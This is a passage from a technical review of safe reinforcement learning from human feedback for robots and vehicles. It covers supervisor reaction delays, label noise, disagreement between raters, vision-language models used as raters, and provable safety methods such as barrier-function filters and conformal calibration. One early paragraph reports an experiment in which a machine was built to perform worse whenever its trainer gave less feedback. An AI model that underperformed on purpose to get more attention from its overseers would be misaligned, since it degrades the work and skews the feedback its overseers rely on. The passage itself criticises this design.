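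Supervisors may miss more hazards when they have less to do, which could cancel much of the gain from training. Suppose a policy causes ten hazards an hour and an alert supervisor misses 2% of them, so 0.2 an hour get through. Training cuts the hazards to one an hour, but the supervisor now misses 15%, so 0.15 an hour get through. The tenfold drop in hazards has reduced the number that get through by only a quarter. Supervisors may also take over later, which makes their takeovers less accurate as training signals.

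Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues describe an experiment in which the machine was designed to perform worse whenever its trainer gave less feedback. This brought more feedback, but the machine's performance suffered, which makes the method hardly suitable for a vehicle on a public road.

### Labels older than the policy

A rater can mark the moment in a recording when a mistake began, which removes most of the guesswork about which actions the feedback applies to. Raters with ample time still make errors, but delay does not cause them.

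Old labels can nevertheless mislead a new policy. Experiments with COACH showed that people's feedback depends on how well the machine has been behaving. Early in training, a supervisor might praise the delivery robot for stopping 30 centimetres from a pedestrian, because it used to bump into people, but object to the same stop months later. A method that stores both labels would average two different standards. Deep TAMER keeps every signal indefinitely, which is reasonable for a 15-minute session but less so for a long project.

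But discarding old labels can make a policy too cautious, as it did for Chirra and colleagues. A compromise would be to have raters judge a sample of old recordings again, then discard only the kinds of label on which their judgments changed.

### What the remedies cost

Showing people a one-second forecast, as in Predictive Preference Learning, could offset a reaction time of about one second. *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (2022) applied a similar idea to remote driving and recruited nine young drivers to test it. The drivers first practised with a large delay, so their results apply to people who have had time to adapt. A run became invalid if the vehicle rolled over or stayed off the road for five seconds, which makes the test less informative about the worst failures.

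A remote operator can also draw a path for the vehicle to follow instead of steering it. In *Trajectory Guidance* (2024), operators used both methods to guide a real vehicle with passengers past a construction site. Following the drawn path took 51 seconds on average, about 10% less than direct steering, but with planning time included, the whole operation took longer than direct steering. Connection delay matters less once the vehicle has its path, but planning takes too long for the method to be used for sudden hazards.

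*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes Expert Intervention Learning as a method that labels states as bad from shortly before a person takes control until shortly before they hand it back. This requires no extra work from the supervisor, but someone has to choose how long before the takeover the label starts.

Suppose the designer blames the actions in the last second before a takeover, which is ten actions at 10 Hz. If the supervisor took 0.7 seconds to respond, three harmless actions are blamed. If they took 2.7 seconds, 17 bad actions count as approved. Takeover times vary so much that no single value suits every case. Spreading the blame over a range of delays, as TAMER does, would reflect this uncertainty but weaken the signal for each action.

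Slowing the machine shortens both the distance it covers while the human reacts and its braking distance. With a reaction time of one second and braking at 5 metres per second squared, a car needs 60 metres to stop from 72 km/h but only about 9 from 20 km/h. However, training takes longer, and the policy gets no training at full speed. Knox and Stone warn that slowing a simulation can change the character of the task, and that slowing a physical machine may be impossible, giving helicopter flight as an example.

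Reviewing recordings between training rounds gives the rater time to find the right moment, and the labels are still fairly recent when training resumes. But this does not protect people during the drive.

Poole and Lee reviewed attempts to detect the electrical brain signals that occur when someone notices an error. These signals peak within about half a second, and the supervisor doesn't have to press anything. However, the supervisor has to wear electrodes and still has to pay attention, and the signals are noisy. Poole and Lee consider it unproven that such feedback is faster or more consistent than a deliberate response.

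Some hazards leave too little time for any of these remedies. If a pedestrian steps out 45 metres ahead of a car that is travelling at 72 km/h and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and the supervisor takes one second to start braking, the car hits the pedestrian at about 44 km/h. A safety filter that detects the pedestrian and starts braking within a tenth of a second stops the car at least 3 metres short.

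## How accurate and consistent the human feedback is

Raters make some mistakes even when they can replay a recording as often as they like. Label noise is the share of labels that differ from a chosen reference. The measured amount therefore depends on the reference, which can be a simulator's reward, another rater's labels, or the same rater's earlier labels.

### Three checks on a rater

To check a rater's agreement with a simulator's built-in reward, a script adds up the reward for each segment and counts how often the rater chose the segment with the lower total. This is quick and exact, but it assumes the built-in reward is correct. If raters disagree with the reward because it is incomplete, the check counts their better judgement as error. The method also cannot be used on real streets, which have no built-in reward.

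Researchers can measure how often raters disagree without a reward function. Rajaram and colleagues put realistic disagreement at around 25%, based on work on language models. If every question has a right answer and each rater independently gets a share ε of them wrong, two raters disagree on a share 2ε(1 − ε) of the questions, so 25% disagreement corresponds to an error rate of about 15% each. But careful raters who want different things could also disagree on 25% of the questions. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy either, because raters can all make the same mistake, such as overlooking a blocked wheelchair ramp.

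Showing raters the same pairs again a week later helps to determine whether they disagree because they answer inconsistently or because they have different standards. If two raters repeat their own answers 98% of the time but disagree with each other on 25% of pairs, they probably have different standards. Repeating the pairs can't reveal a mistake that a rater makes every time.

The most relevant evidence for safety comes from the car-racing study by Kazantzidis and colleagues, where two people disagreed far less often about unsafe clips than about other clips. People may well agree more about danger than about quality, but the two also skipped many questions, probably including the hardest ones.

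### When most labels contradict the reward

Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, compared people's preferences with a simulator's reward for a robot hand manipulating a pen. The preferences contradicted the reward in 60% of comparisons in one dataset and 55% in the other. Yang and colleagues call the preference labels exceptionally noisy and regard them as the main limit on their method's performance.

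Noise alone does not easily explain a rate above 50%. A rater who answered at random would contradict the reward half the time on average, and one who followed the reward but made random mistakes would contradict it less often. In a small dataset, chance could produce a somewhat higher rate. With 100 comparisons, random answers would produce a rate of at least 55% about one time in five and at least 60% about one time in 35. With 1,000 comparisons, even 55% would be very unlikely.

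If the rates are not due to chance, the labels tend to favor behavior that earns less reward, and a policy trained on them should score poorly on that reward. When Yang and colleagues flipped labels for a simulated four-legged robot, performance fell as the share of flipped labels approached 50%. Yet their policies for the pen tasks scored 70.2 and 89.0, while another method trained on human labels for the same tasks scored 4.5 and 14.4.

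One possible explanation is that the raters judged something related to the task but different from the summed reward. Suppose a delivery robot loses one point per second. Two equally long clips, one of it driving towards the customer and one of it driving away, have the same total, but any rater would prefer the first. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that people judge regret, which is how far a segment departs from the best possible decisions, and found that regret predicts real human preferences better than summed reward does. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes comparisons in which most of the raters, drawn from five volunteers, preferred the segment with the lower reward even though the totals were on the screen, because a high-scoring segment can look clumsy. The paper gives an example of this but no count.

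Alternatively, the labels may have contributed little to the scores. The policies learned from fixed recordings, and Yang and colleagues added a term that rewards imitating the recorded behaviour. Training of this kind can produce good policies even from wrong rewards, because it keeps the policy close to competent recorded behaviour. For this reason, Yang and colleagues left the benchmark collection that includes the pen tasks out of their main experiments. Retraining with shuffled labels would help to separate the two explanations, because a score that stayed near 89 would mean the human answers had hardly mattered.

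The 60% therefore measures a mismatch between people and one reward function. It is weak evidence of how often the raters chose the clip they would have disliked on reflection.

### Raters with different standards

Crowdsourcing makes differences between raters hard to avoid. In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained reward networks on comparisons of simulated robots, using labels from 100 crowd workers for walking and maze tasks and from 10 people for robot-arm tasks. They don't report how often the raters disagreed, but they found that a single reward network produced worse walking policies when the labels came from 100 people than when the same number of labels came from 10.

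Their method trains four reward networks, called experts, on top of shared layers. For each segment, another network sets weights g₁ to g₄ that add up to 1, and the reward at each step is

r = g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + g₃r₃ + g₄r₄.

An extra penalty prevents one expert from dominating. On six walking and running tasks, the resulting policies averaged 84.3 on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance, compared with 77.4 for a single expert. With labels from only 10 raters, the two methods performed about equally well.

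The weights depend on the segment and not on who rated it, so the method can learn that different criteria matter in different situations but not that two people have conflicting limits for the same situation. If half the raters accept a robot passing at half a metre and the other half object, the method still has to give both groups the same reward.

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each group of users its own policy. The algorithm assigns each user to the reward network that best predicts that user's labels. It then retrains each network, mainly on the labels of its assigned users, and repeats both steps. The number of groups stays small because someone has to validate every policy before release. For powered exoskeletons, which US regulators classify as medical devices, validation includes risk analysis and clinical evaluation.

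Kim and colleagues simulated 30 users with scripts that weighted three qualities differently, such as posture, energy use and regular gait. Grouping the users produced higher average satisfaction than one shared policy. It usually also did better than a separate policy for each user, because each script had labelled only 50 or 100 segments. But satisfaction remained uneven. On a simulated four-legged robot, it averaged 0.47 out of 1 over all users and 0.17 among the least satisfied 30%. Kim and colleagues leave tests with real people and physical robots to future work.

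The least satisfied users may matter most for safety. Suppose 70% of raters are content with half a metre of clearance, while 30% use a walking frame and need more. A classifier that marks a state as unsafe only when most raters label it unsafe will classify passing at half a metre as safe. The minority's labels will look like a 30% error rate, even though they are correct for those raters.

### What random mistakes cost

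The effect of purely random mistakes is easier to calculate. Let p be the probability that a rater without slips prefers segment A to segment B, and let ε be the flip rate, the probability that a slip reverses the answer. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, a paper on language models, give the probability of a recorded preference for A as

P = (1 − ε) · p + ε · (1 − p).

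Subtracting one half from both sides gives

P − ½ = (1 − 2ε) · (p − ½).

If raters flip a fraction ε of their answers by mistake, the preferred option's lead over 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. For example, if 90% of answers would favour A without mistakes and 20% are flipped, 74% of recorded answers favour A, so the lead falls from 40 percentage points to 24.

More labels can make up for this. The random error in a measured share falls with the square root of the number of answers, so a lead half as large takes four times as many answers to detect equally well. In general, the number needed grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)². The last two columns of the table apply this to the 700 comparisons per task that Christiano and colleagues used for simulated robots, at four seconds each, on the assumption that those answers contained no slips.

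| Flip rate ε | Signal that remains | Labels needed | Comparisons | Rating time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 × | 700 | 47 minutes |
| 0.1 | 80% | 1.6 × | 1,100 | 1.2 hours |
| 0.2 | 60% | 2.8 × | 1,900 | 2.2 hours |
| 0.3 | 40% | 6.3 × | 4,400 | 4.9 hours |
| 0.4 | 20% | 25 × | 17,500 | 19 hours |

The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how accurate real raters were. In Atari games, Christiano and colleagues found that agents trained on human labels often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer labels from a script. If random flips were the only cause, about 11% of the human labels would have been flipped. They suggest other causes too, including differences between contractors and an uneven labelling rate that concentrated labels on a few situations. In the game Qbert, short clips may have been too confusing to judge.

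Randomly flipped labels don't change which of two segments scores higher, but they shrink the difference between the scores. At a flip rate ε of 20%, at most 80% of labels on average favor the better segment. A reward network that fits these labels without correction therefore learns a score difference of at most ln 4, about 1.4, whether the worse segment shows a near miss or a serious collision. Collecting more labels doesn't remove this limit, but including ε in the loss does, provided its value is known.

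### Mistakes that follow a pattern

If each rater mislabels 20% of clips, a majority vote of five is wrong only about 6% of the time, provided their mistakes are independent. But raters who watch the same clip can make the same mistake. If a parked van hides a cyclist from the camera, all five may call the clip safe, and adding more raters would not correct the error.

Raters can also share a false belief about the machine. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) analyses a choice between a risky and a safe action, where a rater who overestimates how well the policy will cope afterwards prefers the risky one. Suppose one clip shows the delivery robot squeezing between a cyclist and the kerb, and the other shows it waiting. A rater who assumes the robot can brake as quickly as a person may choose the first clip every time. The argument is theoretical, but it suggests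 telling raters about the machine's limits before they start.

Other mistakes depend on how hard a scene is to judge. *FARPLS* (2024), which presents an interface for comparing robot recordings, argues that people without robotics expertise may find full-length videos difficult to compare. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) simulated this kind of difficulty with scripted errors in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. In one version, mistakes become more likely the more alike two trajectories are. In another, they occur when the reward network predicts nearly equal total rewards for the two trajectories. A third combines both conditions. The researchers did not measure whether people make these mistakes, and they propose user studies to find out.

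### Rare hazards

When hazards are rare, most warnings can be false even if raters have a low error rate. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 segments in the delivery robot's recordings are unsafe, and raters miss 20% of the unsafe segments and wrongly flag 5% of the safe ones. They would flag 80 unsafe segments and 495 safe ones.

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as unsafe | 80 | 495 | 575 |
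| Passed as safe | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |

Only 14% of the segments that raters flag are unsafe, and 0.2% of the segments they pass as safe are unsafe. The raters judge about 95% of all segments correctly, but a rater who called everything safe without watching would be right about 99% of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore a useless measure here, and researchers need to report missed hazards and false alarms separately.

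With the majority rule that Chirra and colleagues used, the classifier can still learn the correct limit from these labels if the mistakes are random and the robot's sensors can distinguish the hazard from ordinary driving. If the sensors can't, the classifier has only the overall flag rate of about 6% to learn from, so it marks everything as safe.

A second rater can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. If the second rater checks only the flagged segments and both must agree, 72% of the remaining flags are correct, but missed hazards rise from 20 to 36. If both raters watch everything and one flag is enough, they miss only 4 hazards but flag 965 safe segments. These figures assume that the raters make errors independently, but a second rater watching the same camera view would also miss the hidden cyclist.

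The miss rate is also hard to measure from ordinary recordings. An expert who rechecked 1,000 of the passed segments would find only about two hazards. Mixing 100 staged or simulated hazards into the raters' work would be more efficient. If the raters missed 20 of them, the true miss rate for hazards of that kind would probably lie between 13% and 29%. This estimate would not cover hazards that nobody thought to stage.

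### Corrections and the errors they were tested on

*B-Pref* (2021) gave researchers a standard way to simulate imperfect raters. Its scripts can answer with some randomness, give too much weight to the end of a clip, flip answers at a fixed rate, skip pairs, or call similar clips equal. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) cites this work as showing that a 10% rate of wrong labels can substantially harm training. *B-Pref* also tested label smoothing, which adjusts the targets to allow for the 10% of random answers that Christiano and colleagues had assumed. The gain was marginal on a simulated walker with 500 comparisons and scripted flips.

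Later methods try to detect wrong labels. Neural networks tend to learn regular patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a label may be a mistake if a partly trained reward network assigns it a very low probability. RIME, which Cheng and colleagues presented in 2024, keeps labels that fit the network's predictions, discards doubtful ones and reverses those that look clearly wrong. The version that Yuan and colleagues tested reverses a label when the network gives it a probability below about 0.1%.

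A network that selects its own training labels can reinforce its errors. *TREND* trains three reward networks in a ring, using one to three demonstrations of the task. Each network picks the 60% of labels that best fit its predictions and passes them to the next. In tests with simulated robot arms, scripts supplied the comparison labels and flipped 20 to 40% of them at random. With 40% flipped, selection raised the share of training labels that were correct from 60% to about 80% on a hammering task. For every 100 labels, each network then receives about 48 correct and 12 wrong ones, and about 12 correct labels are lost.

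On a button-pressing task with 40% of the labels flipped, a standard algorithm without correction failed completely. The ring of networks succeeded in about 40% of attempts, and adding a single demonstration raised this to about 90%. Much of the robustness therefore came from the demonstration, which was not part of the comparison data.

Filtering works less reliably when the errors follow a pattern. Li, Kethireddy and Das trained policies with RIME while a script gave wrong answers for 30% of pairs. The table shows the average return over five runs:

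| Which answers were wrong | HalfCheetah (run) | Walker (walk) | Quadruped (walk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 473 | 363 | 313 |
| Pairs of similar trajectories | 381 | 517 | 214 |
| Pairs with nearly equal predicted rewards | 182 | 498 | 195 |
| Pairs chosen by both criteria | 295 | 369 | 156 |

Patterned labelling errors did more harm than the same number of random ones on HalfCheetah and Quadruped, but less or about the same on Walker. Returns varied widely between runs, so individual differences are uncertain. Across all the patterns and error rates tested, RIME, the only one of the four algorithms that filters labels, was not the best in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped.

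Filters can also remove correct labels that matter for safety. If nearly all raters overlook blocked wheelchair ramps, the reward network learns that blocking one is harmless. When an attentive rater objects, that correct label fits the network's predictions worst, so the filter discards or reverses it. Having another person review such labels would cost more but would preserve the objection.

*PrefMoE* uses multiple experts to avoid discarding labels. After a script flipped a further 30% of the crowd workers' answers, it kept 88% of its original performance, compared with 74% for the single network. A version of RIME adapted to fixed recordings also lost little performance, but it started from a lower level. On several robot-arm tasks, RIME's filter did worse than no filter, probably because it removed difficult but valid answers.

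| Correction | Errors in the tests | Source of the original labels |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing in *B-Pref* | Random flips | Script |
| RIME | Random flips; later also patterned errors | Script |
| *TREND* | Random flips; also errors by a vision-language model | Script or model |
| *PrefMoE* | Differences between raters, plus random flips | People |
| User groups (Kim and colleagues) | The five *B-Pref* errors, altering 16% or 28% of labels | Script |

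These tests measured task performance, which can stay high even when a policy fails to respond to a rare hazard. None measured whether a learned safety limit still held despite errors in the feedback.

### Vision-language models as raters

A vision-language model can compare thousands of clips without getting tired, so several groups have used one as the rater. Two studies measured how often its answers contradicted the simulator's reward:

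| Model | Task | Labels contradicting the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Open a drawer | 36.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Hammer a nail; press a button | Up to 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | Balance a pole; push a ball into a goal | 45.8%; 46.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion parameters | Balance a pole; push a ball into a goal | 7.0%; 35.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | Balance a pole; push a ball into a goal | 0.8%; 29.6% |

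Huang and colleagues reached about 90% success on the drawer task using Gemini's labels, compared with about 20% for an earlier method without demonstrations or filtering. On the other two tasks, the labels were sometimes no better than chance, and their method also performed poorly. Both model families date from 2024 and early 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to current models.

The pole task shows that an error rate alone doesn't predict how well a policy will perform. With 45.8% of labels flipped at random, training would need about 140 times as many labels, and a policy trained with that many random flips failed completely, with a return of −2,237 (closer to zero is better). The policy trained on the small Qwen model's labels reached −201. Most of that model's mistakes were between images that looked alike, so they did little harm.

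On a road, a car that passes a cyclist with 10 centimetres to spare looks much like one that touches the handlebar, but the consequences are very different. Li, Kethireddy and Das also note that the goal sometimes nearly hid the ball, and that the model, like a human rater, could miss it. A model that replaces human raters may therefore make some of the same mistakes.

### How much of the evidence comes from people

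Of the three studies above that learned a safety limit from labels or comparisons, only the one by Kazantzidis and colleagues used feedback from real people, with two participants. Chirra and colleagues and Li, Ruan and Geng used scripts with access to the true cost.

Real people give the feedback much more often in research on takeovers. Ten of the studies above trained policies on takeovers or corrections and described their supervisors. Nine used real people: the studies by Saunders, Kelly, Luo, Amin, Yu and their respective colleagues, the 2022 study of human-AI copilots, the 2025 studies by Peng and by Cai and their colleagues, and the campus vehicle study. In the tenth, the 2021 study by Peng and colleagues, a trained network took over. Cai and colleagues used people for one test and a simulated supervisor for most of the others. Where the studies report the number of people, it is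 small. Two studies used five students each, and another used two of its own researchers.

Scripts are the standard approach because experiments with people are costly, according to *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022). Tien and colleagues generated comparisons automatically to make their experiments larger and easier to reproduce. Scripts also let researchers change one kind of error at a time, which is impossible with people.

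A script that rates behaviour from the simulator's true state avoids errors that people can make, such as missing something because of the camera angle, misjudging how well the robot can brake or changing their standard during the day. Researchers can add mistakes to the script's ratings, but they have to choose the rate and pattern, and hardly anyone has measured either for people judging danger. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling* makes its scripts slightly more realistic by letting their ratings depend on earlier events that the current state doesn't show, as a person's would after watching the whole recording.

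Real people can do better than a script that simulates a rater, as when Christiano and colleagues' raters taught a four-legged robot to walk by favouring an upright posture. Results from simulated raters may therefore underestimate how useful people are for describing good behaviour. They are more likely to overestimate how useful people are for describing safety limits, because a script with the true cost omits a whole category of hazard only if someone programs it to.

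## What can be guaranteed, and under which assumptions

Several methods that learn from people come with a mathematical proof, and most of these proofs include an assumption about the person. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023), in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*, observe that research on safe robot learning often neglects the possibility of wrong safety signals, whether people give them by accident or on purpose. The proofs also promise different things:

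| Promise | Where it comes from | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| No violation during training | A supervisor who can override every action | Notice every hazard in time and always respond correctly |
| No violation during training | Yes-or-no answers about safety | Answer correctly, or make only random errors that average out |
| A limit on the rate of violations | A cost learned from segment labels | Label every kind of state and never call an unsafe segment safe |
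| Convergence to the right constraint | Corrections that give only a direction | Point the machine in a better direction on average, before it becomes unsafe |
| A limit on lost performance | Predictive Preference Learning | Always know the best correction and carry it out accurately |

### When a supervisor can override everything

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez write that human intervention guarantees zero violations if the person can always provide the right action. That is true, but the condition is very hard to meet, because the person has to notice each hazard, respond in time, and choose a response that works.

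Suppose a supervisor misses 1% of hazards. Over 10,000 hazards, 100 get through on average, and if the misses are independent, the chance of stopping them all is effectively zero. To have a 95% chance of stopping all 10,000, the supervisor could miss only about one hazard in 195,000. A supervisor who also responds wrongly to 1% of the hazards they notice lets 199 through on average.

A policy that learns by trial and error can realistically face ten thousand hazards. The agents that Saunders and colleagues trained on Pong without oversight caused more catastrophes than that. Measured takeover times are also too long for a human overseer to keep a perfect record when hazards appear at close range.

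### Proofs from yes-or-no answers

A machine can avoid some of this risk by asking about an action before trying it. In *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022) assume that an expert can say whether an action is safe in a given state. Their algorithm, SABRE, searches for states where safety is uncertain and uses ideas from active learning to limit its questions. They prove that, under certain technical assumptions, SABRE never takes an unsafe action during training. With high probability, it also ends with a safe policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward.

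In general, the machine keeps every safety rule that fits the answers so far. It may take an action if all the remaining rules classify it as safe, and it asks a person when they disagree. Suppose the delivery robot knows that passing a pedestrian at 1 metre is safe and at 0.3 metres is not. It keeps passing people at 1 metre and asks about 0.65. Each answer halves the range of possible limits, so seven answers locate the limit to within about half a centimetre, without the robot ever having to pass anyone too closely.

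A single wrong answer can make this procedure fail. If the real limit is 0.8 metres and the person calls 0.65 metres safe, the algorithm permanently discards the correct limit. The robot then passes people at 0.65 metres, and none of its remaining rules prompts it to ask again.

The example also relies on safety being regular: if 0.65 metres is safe, so is 0.7. Without some regularity, an answer about one state would give no information about any other. Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, spell out what they need:

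- The probability of a safe label follows a fixed formula, such as 1 / (1 + exp(−f)), where f is a weighted sum of known features. Only the weights are unknown.
- Similar states and actions have similar features.
- The designer knows a cautious policy that changes the state only a little at each step, such as driving at a low constant speed. The further another policy departs from it, the more the state may change.
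- Errors in the labels are independent and average out to zero.

Their method calculates a lower bound on f from the labels and from how far the state can have moved. It then subtracts the most that f could still fall before the end of the run, and allows an action only if the result stays above a threshold. This protects the whole run instead of just the next step. If each step is safe with probability p, then n steps are all safe with probability pⁿ, so 99.9% per step gives 95% over 50 steps. (The printed theorem has 1 − p in place of p, apparently a slip.)

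Looking ahead matters because a machine can reach a state with no safe action left. Wachi and colleagues object that Bennett and colleagues assume a known safe action in every state. For example, even a Formula One driver has no safe action when travelling at 100 km/h one metre from a brick wall.

The assumptions Wachi and colleagues make are restrictive in a different way. The value of f might fall slightly at every step even under the cautious policy, so a longer run needs a larger safety margin. If f can fall by 0.01 per step, a run of 50 steps needs an extra margin of about 0.5, while a ten-minute delivery at ten steps per second needs about 60. They cap f at the square root of the number of features, so a margin of 60 would require at least 3,600 features. The guarantee is therefore much better suited to short tasks.

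They tested the method on 100 randomly generated grid worlds, in which moves went in the intended direction 80% of the time. It took no unsafe actions, compared with an average of 3.3 for a method that checked only the next step. It collected 76% as much reward as an agent that ignored safety, compared with 86% for the one-step method. No people took part, and the researchers generated the safety function to fit their formula, so the test doesn't show what happens when human answers don't fit it.

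A robot can also limit its questions by asking only in unfamiliar situations. Suppose it asks whenever its situation differs by more than 0.1 metres from every situation a person has already judged. If only its distance from a pedestrian matters, between 0 and 5 metres, it can ask at most 50 times. With three such distances, the limit is 50³, or 125,000. Unlike a test of whether several networks disagree, this rule makes the robot ask even when it is confidently wrong. But the person must approve only actions that would still be safe if the situation differed by up to 0.1 metres, and the robot needs a safe way to wait for the answer, which a car on a motorway often lacks.

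### Corrections that cut away wrong constraints

In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) only require a person to nudge the machine in a direction, such as left or up. The size of the nudge doesn't matter, and the person doesn't have to give a correct verdict on each action.

The machine uses model-predictive control (MPC). It plans a short trajectory, carries out the first action and then plans again. Each planned trajectory ξ has to satisfy a safety constraint

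g(ξ) = φ₀(ξ) + θ₁φ₁(ξ) + … + θᵣφᵣ(ξ) ≤ 0,

where the φ are known features and the r weights θ are unknown. To stay within the constraint, the planner minimises

B(ξ, θ) = J(ξ) − γ · ln(−g(ξ)).

J measures how badly the plan does the task, and γ is a positive constant. The logarithmic term grows without limit as g approaches zero, which keeps the plan away from the boundary.

Xie and colleagues assume that nudges, on average, lower B as calculated with the person's own weights. They also assume that the planned trajectory is still safe by the person's standard when the nudge comes. Each nudge therefore rules out the weights for which it would have raised B and those that would make the current plan unsafe. Both conditions are linear in the weights, so each cuts the set of possible weights along a hyperplane.

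After each cut, the algorithm finds the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining set and uses its centre as the new weights. The next cut passes through that centre and removes at least a fraction 1/r of the set, whichever direction the person chooses. If V is the volume of the initial set and v that of a ball of acceptable weights, the number of corrections needed is at most

K = ln(v / V) / ln(1 − 1/r), rounded up.

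In a simulated pendulum task with two weights, the initial set was a square with sides of 8 and the acceptable weights formed a disc with a radius of 0.02. The formula gives a bound of 16 corrections. (Xie and colleagues print 17.28, apparently because they left π out of the disc's area.) Over 50 runs with scripted corrections, the method needed 11.8 on average, compared with 240 for a method that also used the size of each correction. For a simulated arm with five weights, the bound is 69, and the method needed 25 to 30. The bound grows roughly with the square of the number of features, so a long feature list may require many corrections.

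The method can also report failure. If the right weights lie outside the initial set, the cuts push the estimate towards the edge of the set, so the algorithm checks after the maximum number of corrections whether the estimate is very close to the edge. In a pendulum test where the initial set was too small, the algorithm stopped after seven corrections.

However, the theorem behind this check assumes that the right weights exist. If the features don't describe wheelchair ramps, no weights can express the rule against blocking them. The theorem then doesn't apply, and the estimate could settle in the middle of the set without triggering a warning.

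Fifteen people from Arizona State University, all new to the study, tested the method:

| Task | Trials | Success rate | Corrections per successful trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drone flying through a gate | 150 | 89% | 15.7 |
| Simulated arm reaching through a slot | 150 | 89% | 16.5 |
| Real arm pouring water while moving | 75 | 84% | 6.9 |

Between one trial in nine and one in six failed, though learning a constraint from so few corrections is still impressive, particularly on a real arm with people who mostly had no experience of robots. Xie and colleagues name wrong corrections as the main reason for the failures, because a wrong correction can permanently rule out the right weights. In one drone trial, a mistaken "up" at the start was enough to cause failure. On the real arm, they also suspect overly cautious nudges, noisy signals and timing errors. The theorem is still correct,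 but people did not always meet its assumptions.

They suggest tolerating slightly wrong directions or screening out suspicious corrections, and leave both to future work. Tolerating these errors would keep the right weights in the set more often, but each correction would then remove less of it.

Successful trials did not always produce the right constraint either. The drone's targets were all higher than the gate, so people mostly corrected it near the top edge, and the learned boundary was accurate there but wrong at the bottom. Trials could still succeed because the drone only had to fly through the gate without a collision and reach those targets six times in a row. Xie and colleagues expect the drone to fail if someone places a target below the gate. In the pouring task, success meant getting more than 50 grams of water into the sink, regardless of how much the arm spilled.

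This method can also be unsafe during learning. The robot may leave the person's safe region while its weights are still wrong, and the person then has to press an emergency stop.

### Letting preferences tune a safety filter

A safety filter can keep the machine within its limits without waiting for a person to react. One well-studied kind uses a control barrier function, a smooth function h of the state that is zero or positive wherever the machine is safe. The filter allows an action only if

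dh/dt ≥ −α · h,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. The closer the machine gets to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach. If the policy proposes an action that breaks the inequality, the filter replaces it with the nearest action that satisfies it.

For the delivery robot, let h be the distance to a stationary pedestrian minus half a metre. Driving towards the pedestrian at speed v reduces h by v metres per second, so the inequality becomes v ≤ α · h. With α = 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second when it is 2.5 metres away, but at no more than 0.5 metres per second when it is 1 metre away. Whatever action the policy outputs, the robot never gets closer than half a metre to the pedestrian.

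This holds for every positive α, provided that the robot can brake hard enough. While the filter limits the speed, the robot has to decelerate at α · v. A robot with a top speed of 2 metres per second that can brake at 3 metres per second squared can therefore use any α up to 1.5. It starts to slow down 4.5 metres from the pedestrian at α = 0.5, which may look timid, and 1.8 metres away at α = 1.5, which may feel aggressive.

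People can safely choose between these settings. Raters compare recordings made with different values of α, a Bradley–Terry model turns their answers into scores, and the algorithm picks the value between 0 and 1.5 with the highest score. Careless ratings can make the robot annoying, but they can't make it break the half-metre limit. The same approach works for any parameter, as long as the search stays within the range the proof covers.

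Raters' preferences must not set the parameters that the proof depends on. If the distance sensor can read 0.2 metres too high, the filter has to subtract 0.2 metres from every reading. Raters would probably prefer the robot without this margin, because it would hesitate less and the recordings would not show them why the margin was there.

The guarantee also depends on choosing the right h. Wachi and colleagues point out that people have to define a control barrier function by hand, and that a suitable one is often hard to find. The function in the example ignores wheelchair ramps, and a pedestrian can still walk up to a stopped robot. Learning the filter from data introduces other problems. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez discuss a safety layer that uses a learned model to predict costs one step ahead. This layer can't enforce limits that depend on a longer period, and its guarantee depends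 heavily on how accurate the predictions are.

### Calibrating a warning on labelled hazards

Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can limit the miss rate for hazards that nobody can describe with a formula. Suppose a network scores the danger at each moment of driving, and the robot stops when the score reaches a threshold. An engineer takes 99 hazards that people have labelled and sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest of their scores. A new hazard from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of scoring below the threshold and being missed.

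This works even if the network is poor, but a poor network will cause many needless stops. The 5% is an average over possible sets of 99 hazards, so the miss rate for any particular threshold may be higher or lower. Guaranteeing a miss rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 labelled hazards.

Here, human raters supply the examples. If they consistently overlook blocked ramps, those cases never enter the calibration set, and the 5% doesn't apply to them. It also stops applying when the hazards change, for instance after the robot moves to another city or when retraining gives the policy new ways to fail.

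### Checking the person as well

If a supervisor misses 1% of 10,000 hazards and an automatic check misses 10%, about 10 hazards get past both, assuming their misses are independent. The check adds little if both tend to miss the same hazards, such as a cyclist hidden behind a parked van. An automatic check can also guard against a supervisor who takes over and does the wrong thing.

SafeHIL-RL was designed for such unreliable guidance. According to Yu and colleagues, it uses shared control based on a potential field. Potential fields generally assign higher values to positions nearer obstacles. Shared control can weaken a mistaken command before it reaches the wheels.

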